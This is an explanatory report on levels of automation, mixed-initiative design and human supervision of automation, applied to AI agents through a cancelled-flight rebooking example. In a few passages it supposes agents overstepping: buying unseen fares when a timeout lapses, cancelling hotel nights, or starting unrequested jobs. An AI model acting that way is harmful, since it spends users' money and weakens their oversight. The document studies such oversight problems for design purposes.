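# Mixed-initiative and human-centered automation design, applied to AI agents

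## What are mixed initiative, levels of automation and human-centered automation?

Mixed-initiative interaction, levels of automation and human-centered automation are three ideas about how people and machines should share work. Levels of automation and human-centered automation came out of engineering research on aircraft, undersea vehicles and control rooms. Mixed initiative came from computer science, where researchers wanted dialogue programs in which either the person or the program could ask the questions. All three ideas are decades older than the AI agents researchers now apply them to. For example, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Passi, 2026) draws on this older work to argue that current agents weaken the human oversight they depend on.

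In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may start an action, ask a question or take over a step. A level of automation describes how much of the deciding and acting a machine does, on a scale from "the person does everything" to "the machine decides and acts alone". The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. Human-centered automation is the design tradition, begun in aviation, which holds that a person should stay in command of automated systems and informed about them. A designer can follow it at almost any level of automation.

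### A cancelled flight

This report uses one example throughout. A woman is on her way to a work meeting in another city when the airline cancels her flight. She tells her personal agent, in one sentence, to fix the trip. The agent may rebook the flight, pay the fare difference, cancel a hotel night she no longer needs and write to the colleagues expecting her.

Companies already offer agents that manage schedules and make purchases for people. Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* (2026) lists Meta Muse, Claude Duet and OpenAI Dots among them. Such tasks require a lot of access. In Open to Debate's *Transcript* of the debate, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says that even to arrange a birthday dinner, an agent needs access to the user's contacts, credit card and perhaps calendar, as well as control of the browser.

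The program in the example is a general-purpose agent, an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, then plans and acts across many tools with little step-by-step direction. The woman is its user, the person it works for and whom its designers expect to supervise it. Some writers prefer "principal", a term from the economics of delegation. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses "principal" for any person or organization an agent acts for, and reserves "user" for individuals.

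Engineers also divide a task into stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the cancelled flight, these are finding the seats still on sale, comparing them, picking one and buying it. An agent might do all the searching and comparing and leave the purchase to the user. Calling that "half automated" would not show which stages the agent handles.

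Control also needs to be divided, and this reference uses its own four forms: setting the goal, directing the steps, judging the result, and stopping or undoing the work. It separates them because a user can have one without the others. The woman who types one sentence has set the goal but directed no steps. She can judge the result if the agent shows her the new itinerary before she leaves for the airport. Whether she can undo it depends largely on the airline's fare rules, which interface designers don't set.

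People who supervise automation face two hazards, the out-of-the-loop problem and approval fatigue. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly and less well when they must take over a task that a machine has been doing for them. A traveller whose agent has made every booking for two years may struggle to argue with a ticket desk when the agent fails. Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention when a system asks them to approve many actions, most of them harmless. If the agent asks the traveller to confirm each search, each page it opens and each draft message, she may well approve a non-refundable fare without checking it.

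### Where the ideas came from

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. It included a short list of what people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively (including calculating) and doing many things at once. Engineers took the list as practical advice to give each job to whichever did it better.

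Fitts and his colleagues were careful to compare people only with the machines of their own day. That caution was justified, because their list is now partly out of date. They listed improvising as a human strength, but an agent that rewrites an itinerary after a cancellation is improvising in the ordinary sense.

The phrase "mixed initiative" entered computing in 1970, when Jaime Carbonell, at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, described SCHOLAR, a program that tutored students in the geography of South America. Earlier teaching programs took students through questions and answers that an author had written in advance. SCHOLAR stored facts in a network and composed its questions and answers from them, so a student could interrupt the quiz to ask a question and then resume it. Researchers later applied the idea to everyday software. One of them, Horvitz, did so in *Uncertainty, Action,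 and Interaction* (1999) and published a set of principles for mixed-initiative interfaces the same year.

Supervisory control developed as a research field over roughly the same years, with Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a central figure. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. One problem that motivated the field was signal delay. An operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm on the Moon waits more than two seconds to see the effect of each movement, and so ends up moving a little, waiting, and moving again. Sending the arm a small goal, letting a computer on the spot use feedback to carry it out, and then checking the result is far quicker. The operator no longer directs each step but keeps the other forms of control.

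Airline pilots, a much larger workforce, came to work under the same arrangement. From the 1980s, flight computers could follow a programmed route for most of a journey, so pilots spent more of their time programming and monitoring them. Researchers recorded pilots' confusion about what the automation was doing and what it would do next. In response, Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, set out principles of human-centered automation. He reasoned that because pilots are responsible for the flight, they have a right to command and to be informed.

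Fitts, Sheridan and Billings all had in mind trained operators who had a known machine, a known task and an employer who paid for their practice hours. The woman with the cancelled flight has none of these advantages. In the 1990s, what to build for people like her became the subject of the best-known argument in the field.

### The debate of 1997

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated twice in early 1997, first in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and then in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Someone from Apple refereed the March debate (CHI 97, 1997). *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), published at the end of the year, contains excerpts from the debates.

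Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, which means operating software by acting on visible objects in small, quick, reversible steps, as when a user drags a file into a folder. He had coined the term in 1982, and he wanted the screen to respond within a tenth of a second.

Shneiderman's best argument came from a chart of 4,700 cases at the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice, where staff had to decide on a young offender's treatment plan within 25 days. His laboratory plotted each offender's age against the days until a decision. Many cases were far above the limit. The chart also showed some odd lines of dots, which the researchers took for a bug until they clicked on them and found young people from one county, all brought in on one day for possession of narcotics after drug raids. A person could see the pattern at a glance, but nobody had thought to look for it, and Shneiderman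 doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to do so.

He also doubted that software could easily determine people's intentions, or that "vague statements are usually effective" as instructions. His position for the March debate, set out in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, repeatedly returned to responsibility. He argued that people can take responsibility for the outcome when they can see and predict what their software will do. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents let programmers and operators avoid that responsibility, and he said he could produce plenty of press articles that blamed the computer.

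Maes argued for interface agents, which she usually called software agents. She meant programs that are tailored to one person's habits and interests, adapt as those interests change, keep running while the person does something else, and take the initiative. She compared them to a travel agent, who buys a ticket based on what they know about the customer.

Maes based her case on users being overloaded. Direct manipulation dated from a time when one person used one computer and had put every file on it herself. The World Wide Web was vast, unstructured and different every day, and Maes pointed out that its new users could not program their video recorders. Designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons. People with too much to do delegate, and she expected computer users to do the same. She also argued that better interfaces do not help with jobs people don't want to do. She said that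 even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still would not repair it.

In her written position, Maes described mixed initiative without using the term, as a cooperative process in which people and agents both "initiate communication, monitor events and perform tasks".

Both sides conceded a good deal. Maes had written that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation", but on stage in January she called direct manipulation and delegation complementary. An agent works through an application much as its user does, so the application still needs a good interface, and users must be able to bypass the agent. She granted that people who delegate a skill will to some extent fail to learn it, but this did not worry her as long as help was a phone call away. She also accepted that users "must never feel out of control" and that the most successful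 agents so far were practically invisible.

Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He welcomed adaptive algorithms underneath the interface, provided that the user could still predict what the interface would do, just as a car engine adjusts itself constantly while the driver only turns the key and steps on the gas. He praised Firefly, a recommendation service from Maes's group that learned people's tastes in entertainment, but remarked that he had searched its website for agents and found none. He even favored more automation, if it preserved the user's sense of control and responsibility. By the end, an audience member asked whether the future belonged to a "Shneider-Maes", a combination of the two approaches.

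Maes said they still disagreed because they had studied different problems. Shneiderman's users were professionals with orderly data, while hers were casual users of a disorderly web. That explains much of their disagreement, but it leaves out the consequences of mistakes, which came up only because someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes answered that she had deliberately kept to applications where errors were minor, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman cited Sheridan's work on supervisory control and said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it would have helped.

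Maes and Shneiderman never quite agreed on who is responsible for what an agent does. Maes thought that people should answer for their agents, as for any software they run. Shneiderman thought responsibility was less clear-cut, and gave an example from the March debate. A colleague had photographed the speakers with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that the photographer and the manufacturer might each be partly responsible too.

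The debate provides little evidence. Shneiderman showed videos of his systems and Maes described hers, but neither presented a trial in which people did the same task with and without an agent. Shneiderman closed by pleading with the audience to run such studies.

In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that the disagreement had started from "the question of control", and he went on to propose a framework that treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions. He still takes a similar position. In the abstract of his keynote for CHIIR (2026), a conference on information retrieval, he promotes "supertools" that amplify human abilities and clarify responsibility. Maes also gave a keynote in 2026, titled "Designing AI Interaction for Human Flourishing", at the conference series where the two had first debated (Cyprus Conferences, *ACM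 IUI 2026*, 2026). On titles alone, the two sound closer than they did in 1997.

The argument has spread beyond interface design. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan object that too much AI research aims to replace human labor and too little aims to work with people. They trace their alternative to human-computer interaction and admit that it remains a minority position.

Maes and Shneiderman were due to resume their debate in Detroit on 4 November 2026, in a keynote at UIST, a conference on user interface technology. The organizers' announcement, UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), declares neither side the winner of the original debate. Direct manipulation became the basis of graphical and touch interfaces, while Maes's agents came into use under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots. Three weeks after the scheduled date, the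 conference website still had only the announcement, and no report of what the two said could be found.

### From Kasbah to the trip agent

The agents that Maes described in 1997 were small. Letizia read ahead while a person browsed the web and pointed out nearby links that matched the user's interests. The Remembrance Agent showed earlier e-mails from the sender of the message on the screen. Kasbah went furthest because it could make deals. A student selling a second-hand U2 album would tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and hold out on price until near the end. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial across MIT, which had 15,000 people.

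The Kasbah agent had very little to decide, because the student had chosen the object, price range, deadline and even the bargaining style before it started. The goods were cheap, the market was an experiment on one campus, and the student could judge the outcome from one number.

A general-purpose agent has no such frame. Ferreira describes current systems as reading instructions, calling tools, revising plans, checking their progress against a goal and continuing until the task appears complete. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, reports that the coding agent Claude Code works for hours on its own, and sees explosive growth in personal agents for everyone else. Without a program written for cancelled flights, the agent of the woman in the example can read the airline's rebooking page, find that the new arrival is a day late, infer that the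 first hotel night is now useless, look up the hotel's terms and draft the apology to her colleagues. In 1997 each of those steps would have needed its own software, and no software could have made the inference that connects them.

As a result, part of Shneiderman's case is out of date. He counted natural-language interfaces as a failure and cited a list of discontinued products as evidence, but people now successfully instruct agents in ordinary sentences every day. His doubt about vague statements has held up better, though the difficulty has changed. An agent can act on "repair my trip", but to do so it must settle everything the sentence leaves open, such as whether a 5 a.m. departure or an extra $400 is acceptable. Kasbah made its users answer the equivalent questions before it did anything, and some designers would bring back a little of that. Huxiu's *当AI开始替你行动，界面开始不再像界面* (2026),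 an article on how agents change interfaces, describes a hypothetical traveller who tells an agent to follow past preferences and to ask only above 3,000 yuan or where there is a risk. This spending limit serves the same purpose as the student's $9 floor.

Newer systems take less initiative than older ones in starting work. Letizia and the Remembrance Agent made unprompted suggestions, while most current agents, Ferreira observes, still wait for a request, a schedule or another outside trigger before running through a long series of steps. Newer agents take the initiative in carrying out those steps, when they can act on a wrong guess.

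Maes could set aside the harm errors could cause because her agents mostly made suggestions. The trip agent also serves an untrained user, but it can spend the user's money on a nonrefundable fare, cancel a hotel room in a city that has since sold out, and send her colleagues a message that they will read before she does.

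## What do levels of automation measure, and do they fit AI agents?

The ten-level scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how a person at the surface could operate the arms and sensors of a vehicle deep underwater. Engineers could not yet build a robot that would do one-off undersea jobs alone, but they could build one that was partly automated. At MIT, T. L. Brooks was working on a mechanical arm whose operator could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, replay them with one button, and take back control by pulling on a stick.

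Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the idea, held by most people at the time, that a system is either automated or not.

### Ten ways to share a decision

| Level | Who proposes | Who decides | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person, who hands over only the execution | Nothing new |
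| 2 | The machine lists options | The person | The options |
| 3 | The machine lists options and recommends one | The person, who may ignore the advice | The options and the advice |
| 4 | The machine picks one action | The person, who may or may not do it | The chosen action |
| 5 | The machine | The person, who must approve before the machine acts | The chosen action, in advance |
| 6 | The machine | The machine, unless the person stops it in time | The chosen action, in advance |
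| 7 | The machine | The machine | What it did, always |
| 8 | The machine | The machine | What it did, if the person asks |
| 9 | The machine | The machine | What it did, if the machine judges that the person should know |
| 10 | The machine | The machine, including whether to do the job at all | What it did, if the machine judges that the person should know |

Up to level 4, the machine does more of the proposing at each level, but the person still chooses. For the woman with the cancelled flight, an agent at level 2 would list the seats left tonight. At level 3 it would also recommend one, and at level 4 it would show her a single flight and leave her to buy it.

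Levels 5 and 6 look alike on a screen, since both display a chosen flight and a button. If the traveller does nothing, a level 5 agent waits, but a level 6 agent buys the ticket when the time runs out. A traveller who has fallen asleep or switched off her phone then pays for a flight she never saw.

From level 7 up, the machine does the whole job. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. At level 10, the machine can also start a job on its own, so an AI agent might rebook a trip that nobody had asked it to change.

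The numbers therefore only rank the levels. Moving from 5 to 6 reverses the default, while moving from 7 to 8 removes a notification, so it makes no sense to treat these steps as equal or to average the numbers. The scale also leaves out two of the four forms of control. Below level 10, it assumes that a person has set the goal, and no level covers whether anyone can undo the result.

Sheridan and Verplank designed the scale for a single elementary decision, a limit that later users often forgot. Its wording has also changed. In a version from 2000, the machine offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

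### A level for each stage

That later version appeared in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, although machines also help people find things out. Their model therefore gives each of the four stages of automation its own level.

The levels mean something different at each stage. A machine that gathers information might only point a sensor where the operator wants it, or it might highlight the important items or hide the rest. In analysis, a simple aid projects a trend into the future, and a more advanced one combines several measurements into one figure. Their example of automated action is a photocopier, whose user can sort the pages by hand or let the machine sort, collate and staple them.

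To apply the model, a designer picks a stage, proposes a level of automation for it and asks how that level would affect the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues name four things to check: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency (failing to check a machine that is usually right) and loss of skill. If the level passes, the designer considers secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is, how risky its decisions and actions are, and how easily it fits with other systems. If there is a problem at either step, the designer tries another level. For air traffic control, the researchers favoured high automation of information gathering and analysis, provided it was reliable, and much lower automation of risky decisions.

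Their criteria suit a controller who works the same screen every day and must be able to take over, but they suit the traveller less well. She delegated the booking to reduce her workload, and she may not mind losing her skill at rebooking flights. The secondary criteria probably matter most to her, because she most fears a wrong purchase that she can't reverse.

### Placing the trip agent

At the gathering stage the trip agent has a high level of automation. It decides which websites to open and which seats to leave out, and the traveller would have to ask to find out. Analysis is much the same, since the agent weighs price against arrival time and presents a ranking. For choosing and carrying out, the level depends on which action she has in mind. A cautious designer might settle on something like this:

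| Action | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for seats | The agent searches and shows its list on request | 8 |
| Rebooking free of charge | The agent books, then tells her | 7 |
| Cancelling a hotel night | The agent announces it and waits an hour for an objection | 6 |
| Paying a $400 fare difference | The agent asks first | 5 |
| Writing to colleagues | The agent drafts a message, which she may send | 4 |

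The agent operates at five different levels during this one errand. An average of 6 would be accurate only for the hotel cancellation, so it would misdescribe the payment, where she could lose the most money. A single number for the choosing stage would fail for the same reason.

The right level can also change while the agent works. Level 5 is sensible for the $400 fare in the afternoon. But at eleven at night, with two seats left and the traveller's phone off, level 5 may make her miss her meeting.

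Parasuraman and colleagues could expect a designer to know a system's functions before assigning levels to them, because a system such as an autopilot has a fixed list. A general-purpose agent decides some of its steps as it works, so it may consider actions that nobody has assigned a level to. For example, an agent handling a hotel booking might read the hotel's terms, find that bookings are transferable, and consider giving the room to a colleague who arrives a day earlier. The designer has to either set a default for unforeseen actions or let the agent judge which ones need permission. In the second case, the agent partly chooses its own level of automation.

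### Calls to abandon levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The military had by then spent years funding studies of them. The Board's task force had reviewed many of these studies and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers, and in some ways harmful. It also thought the services were making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing.

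The task force complained that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the work that it and its operator do together. It also objected that levels suggest a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a person may handle some functions while the computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once, as the trip agent is. The task force also criticized using levels as a roadmap for development. It concluded that programs that did this had produced machines with particular functions when the military needed resilience.

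The Defense Science Board wanted designers to stop using levels and instead assign each mental task explicitly to the person or the computer, then examine the result from three angles. The first is the user's rank, since a vehicle operator and a mission commander need different help. The second is the phase of the mission. The third is the trade-offs in the design, such as between having the computer produce a plan efficiently and being able to revise that plan easily when things change. Phases matter for the trip agent too, because searching the night before, rebooking at the gate with ten minutes to spare and claiming a refund a week later call for different ways of dividing the work between the person and the agent. But the framework provides no rating for comparing agents, which may not matter to a designer but makes it less useful to a person choosing between products.

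The Board's report prompted a sharper attack in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). The first myth it lists is that autonomy is one-dimensional, and the second is that autonomy has clearly separated levels. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An agent that could complete any booking but must ask before each payment is highly self-sufficient but not very self-directed. One that spends without asking and overlooks a missed connection has little self-sufficiency and a lot of self-directedness, which makes it the more dangerous of the two. The paper also rejects the ideas that autonomous machines simply replace people and that full autonomy would end the need for collaboration.

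These arguments are strong against rating a whole machine with a single number, but weaker against the 2000 model, which already allowed one system to have different levels at different stages. The Board's emphasis on phases still adds something, because the 2000 model doesn't explain how levels should change as a job goes on.

Sheridan answers part of the criticism in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, where he says the 1978 scale was never intended as guidance for design. In 2000 he was already surprised at how seriously people took it. This is a fair defence of the original report, but it doesn't apply to the stages model, which Sheridan and his co-authors offered as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far.

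The dispute continued among researchers who had built their work on levels. David Kaber had worked with Mica Endsley on *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of intermediate levels in a control task. In 2018 he questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks and their usefulness in design. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), published online before the printed exchange, Wickens defended the frameworks but accepted that the model could benefit from both simplification and elaboration.

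Wickens defends levels of automation because they help predict human performance. He combines stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more at any stage or takes over a later one. The theory is that as the degree rises, people do better while the automation works and worse when it fails. If so, a level helps a designer anticipate how automation will affect the person, even if the designer learns little about the machine from it. Someone still has to work out the degree for the function in question, which is harder when an agent devises its own steps. Shneiderman's objection is more fundamental, because he rejects any single scale on which more automation must mean less human control.

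### Five roles for the user

Levels of automation are still in use despite this criticism. Car makers and regulators use the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, from the standards body SAE International. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts them to artificial agents in general. Her examples start with a factory arm that repeats fixed motions (L0) and a grammar checker that waits for approval (L1). A surgical robot that hands control back to the surgeon when unexpected bleeding occurs is at L3. At the top level, a digital agronomist runs a farm without oversight. Because the machine changes from level to level, ability and independence rise together, and a reader could easily conclude that a more capable machine must be more independent.

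In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) try to break that link. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

To show that the level is a choice, they describe one agent at all five levels and keep everything else the same. The agent always uses the same model, shares a computer with its user, and has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

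As an operator (level 1), the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, offers completions when she starts to write code, and summarizes a report if she asks. It doesn't decide which sources to trust, because that requires judgment, and it takes no action without her request or approval. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

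At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, which she edits herself. She assigns it the reading, keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself, and they work in parallel on a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can take over the agent's work at any time, for example if it keeps repeating the same steps or invents references.

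At level 3, the agent leads and the user becomes a consultant. The agent asks her which parts of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with her. She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, such as a new plan, but she may be unable to take over the work or edit it herself.

An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission. She sees its plan, but the agent doesn't ask her opinion of it. The agent chooses the datasets itself and interrupts her when a tool requires an access key. Before writing up the findings, it asks her to confirm a short bulleted format. It might have asked a consultant (level 3) what she wanted from the report. In the trip example, the agent would ask a consultant "Is it worse to arrive late tonight or to leave at 5 a.m.?" and an approver "Buy the 5 a.m. flight?"

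The observer at level 5 can only read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed test environments and for material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

The consultant role is the most useful addition to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. On that scale, a person can choose, approve, veto or receive a report, but has no chance to explain partway through what she wants. A traveller who said only "fix the trip" needs that chance more than another approval button. The other roles match the older levels only loosely. An approver's agent works at level 5 for consequential actions and at level 7 or above for everything else, so the approver role spans several levels.

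### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues make a good case, up to a point, that an agent's autonomy can be set separately from its ability. A developer can make a very able agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended if the job is small. Their example of the latter is an agent that only processes calculations in the background all day. They also treat "agency", an agent's capacity to act on its intentions, as something developers can adjust separately from autonomy, because restricting an agent's tools is different from requiring it to check with its user.

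A developer can choose an agent's role, but whether the agent can fill it depends on its ability. A good level 3 agent has to know when a question is worth asking and what its user can usefully answer. A level 4 agent has to recognize which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also only sketched the five versions of their running example and did not build them or watch people use them.

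Feng and colleagues wanted to keep an agent's ability separate from its developer's design decisions, but their proposed test blurs the distinction further. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But an agent can fail the first round because its developer made it wait for permission or because it isn't good enough at the task. Unless the evaluators look at why it stopped, the level they assign could reflect either cause.

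The test matters because its outcome would be the basis for a certificate. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, with an argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that agent with a specific set of tools in a specific setting. Adding a tool would require renewing the certificate.

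A certificate of this kind would cap an agent's independence, not the harm it can do. Feng and colleagues themselves compare a level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a level 4 agent that can do so after one click from its user. The agents have different levels but pose about the same risk.

### Stakes, tools and other agents

The roles don't describe what the agent can damage. An approver might be confirming the layout of a report or the sale of a house. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) try to account for this in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is for organizations that build their own agents. They keep the five roles and add twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. One is autonomy again. The others include what the agent is authorized to do, how many systems it reaches, whether its actions are reversible, how many people a mistake would affect and whether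 it controls other agents.

The trip agent gets a 3 on this rubric for carrying out full transactions and another for reaching other companies' systems, although a mistake would mostly hurt one person. A single 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier, so the trip agent is high-risk whether its user is an operator or an approver, and whether it is paying a $20 change fee or a $2,000 fare. Liu and colleagues say that averaging the scores helps to separate low risk from medium, but their low tier requires a 1 on every dimension, so under the rule as stated the highest score determines the tier. The rubric covers tools and reversibility, which the roles omit, but it is too coarse to determine which of the agent's actions should need approval.

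Another gap in the 1978 scale is that it brings in initiative, the authority to begin something, only at level 10. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes initiative explicit by building five levels from four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it into smaller ones, to start new tasks and to rearrange who works with whom. In this model, the level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so one agent can hold several levels in the same project. That suits the trip agent much better than a fixed label.

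Hasan and colleagues then match their levels to the older scale, but the fit is poor at the top. They equate their most independent agent with levels 8 to 10, which mostly describe how little the system tells the person, yet none of their four kinds of authority concerns reporting. An agent that starts its own tasks, reorganizes its team and reports every move therefore has no proper place on the older scale. Their paper sets out a vision and illustrates it with one software tool, so it is still unknown whether teams would work better with these levels.

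A single level for a single user fits less well when several agents are involved. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. The traveller might be an approver for her own agent, which passes the hotel problem to a booking agent that it can only observe. She has no role toward the booking agent, yet that agent may give up her room. Liu and colleagues assign the whole group the highest risk tier among its members, which is cautious but doesn't establish which agents she could stop.

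Role scales also describe what a developer intended. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent, along with others such as consistent memory and the ability to learn. It also cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which participants were unsure what their agents could do and what their own part should be. Some hesitated to type a prompt because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

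## What happens to people who supervise automated work?

People who know they should take over from a machine can still do it badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, explains why. Wickens follows the same reasoning in his theory that automation helps people while it works and hurts them when it fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

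A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable may automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Because the machine handles the routine cases, the cases left to the operators are rare and difficult.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies of operators changing a process from one setting to another. Experienced operators moved it smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshot and corrected, so the process swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do this may be a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of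 practice.

Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge thought operators would understand and remember little from classroom lessons without practice. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned while running them by hand.

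Even an operator with intact skills has to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process and work out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time for this.

Watching an automated system does not keep people ready to intervene. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

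Bainbridge's next point applies most directly to AI agents. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, works faster and considers more factors, the operators can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgment the company had found inadequate. She called this an "impossible task".

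Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a failing engine. The pilot did not know the engine was failing until the autopilot failed too, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

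Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, giving them a simulator.

She inferred that weaknesses in skill, memory and attention would combine to make takeovers fail. The studies she cited dealt with each separately, and she ran no experiment of her own.

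Parts of her argument fit the woman with the cancelled flight better than others. Booking a flight takes little manual skill, so the traveller has little to lose. Awareness is a bigger problem. A plant operator is at least on shift and near the right screen, but the traveller may be at dinner when her agent reports that the airline has refused her card. She then has forty minutes to find a seat, without knowing which flights the agent has already ruled out or whether it has cancelled her hotel.

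### Experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge to a decision, and tested how people performed when it failed and they had to carry on without it. People took longer to decide after the failure, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the expert system was working.

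Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including lapses of attention, too much trust in the machine and changes in the feedback people received. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who review a decision take in less about the situation than people who have to make it. If that is right, a louder alarm will not solve the problem, because an operator who notices it will still lack the understanding that comes from making the decision.

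Kaber and Endsley then looked for the best way to divide a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students played a simple game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved toward the centre of a screen. The students earned points for removing boxes and lost points for any that got through. There were always too many boxes to remove, so the students needed a strategy. Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation that they had designed. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated options, selected one and carried it out.

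Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked about the state of the screen, to measure situation awareness.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions themselves and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together, perhaps because this overloaded them. Once the options had been generated, it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer selected one. Students let the most boxes through when they had no automation.

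Endsley and Kaber reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people did better in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but found it harder to recover when the automation failed. On this evidence, a traveller who picks her own flight and lets an agent buy it would do well normally, but would find it harder to fix a failed purchase than if she had bought the ticket herself.

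These experiments test only half of Bainbridge's argument. Students can lose track of a game in ten minutes, but forty minutes of play is too short to test whether skills fade over years.

Drivers have to take over at speed, but according to data that Schwarz cites, they may need about 15 seconds to get a highly automated car back under control and as many as 40 before it is fully steady. Merat (2019), summarizing the views of a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, says there is no "concrete evidence" for the common claim that rising levels of automation reduce drivers' part in driving and so their ability to step in. Both can be right, because slow takeovers show that drivers need time to return to a task they have left, but not that the delay grows with each level of automation.

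### Does more automation make failures worse?

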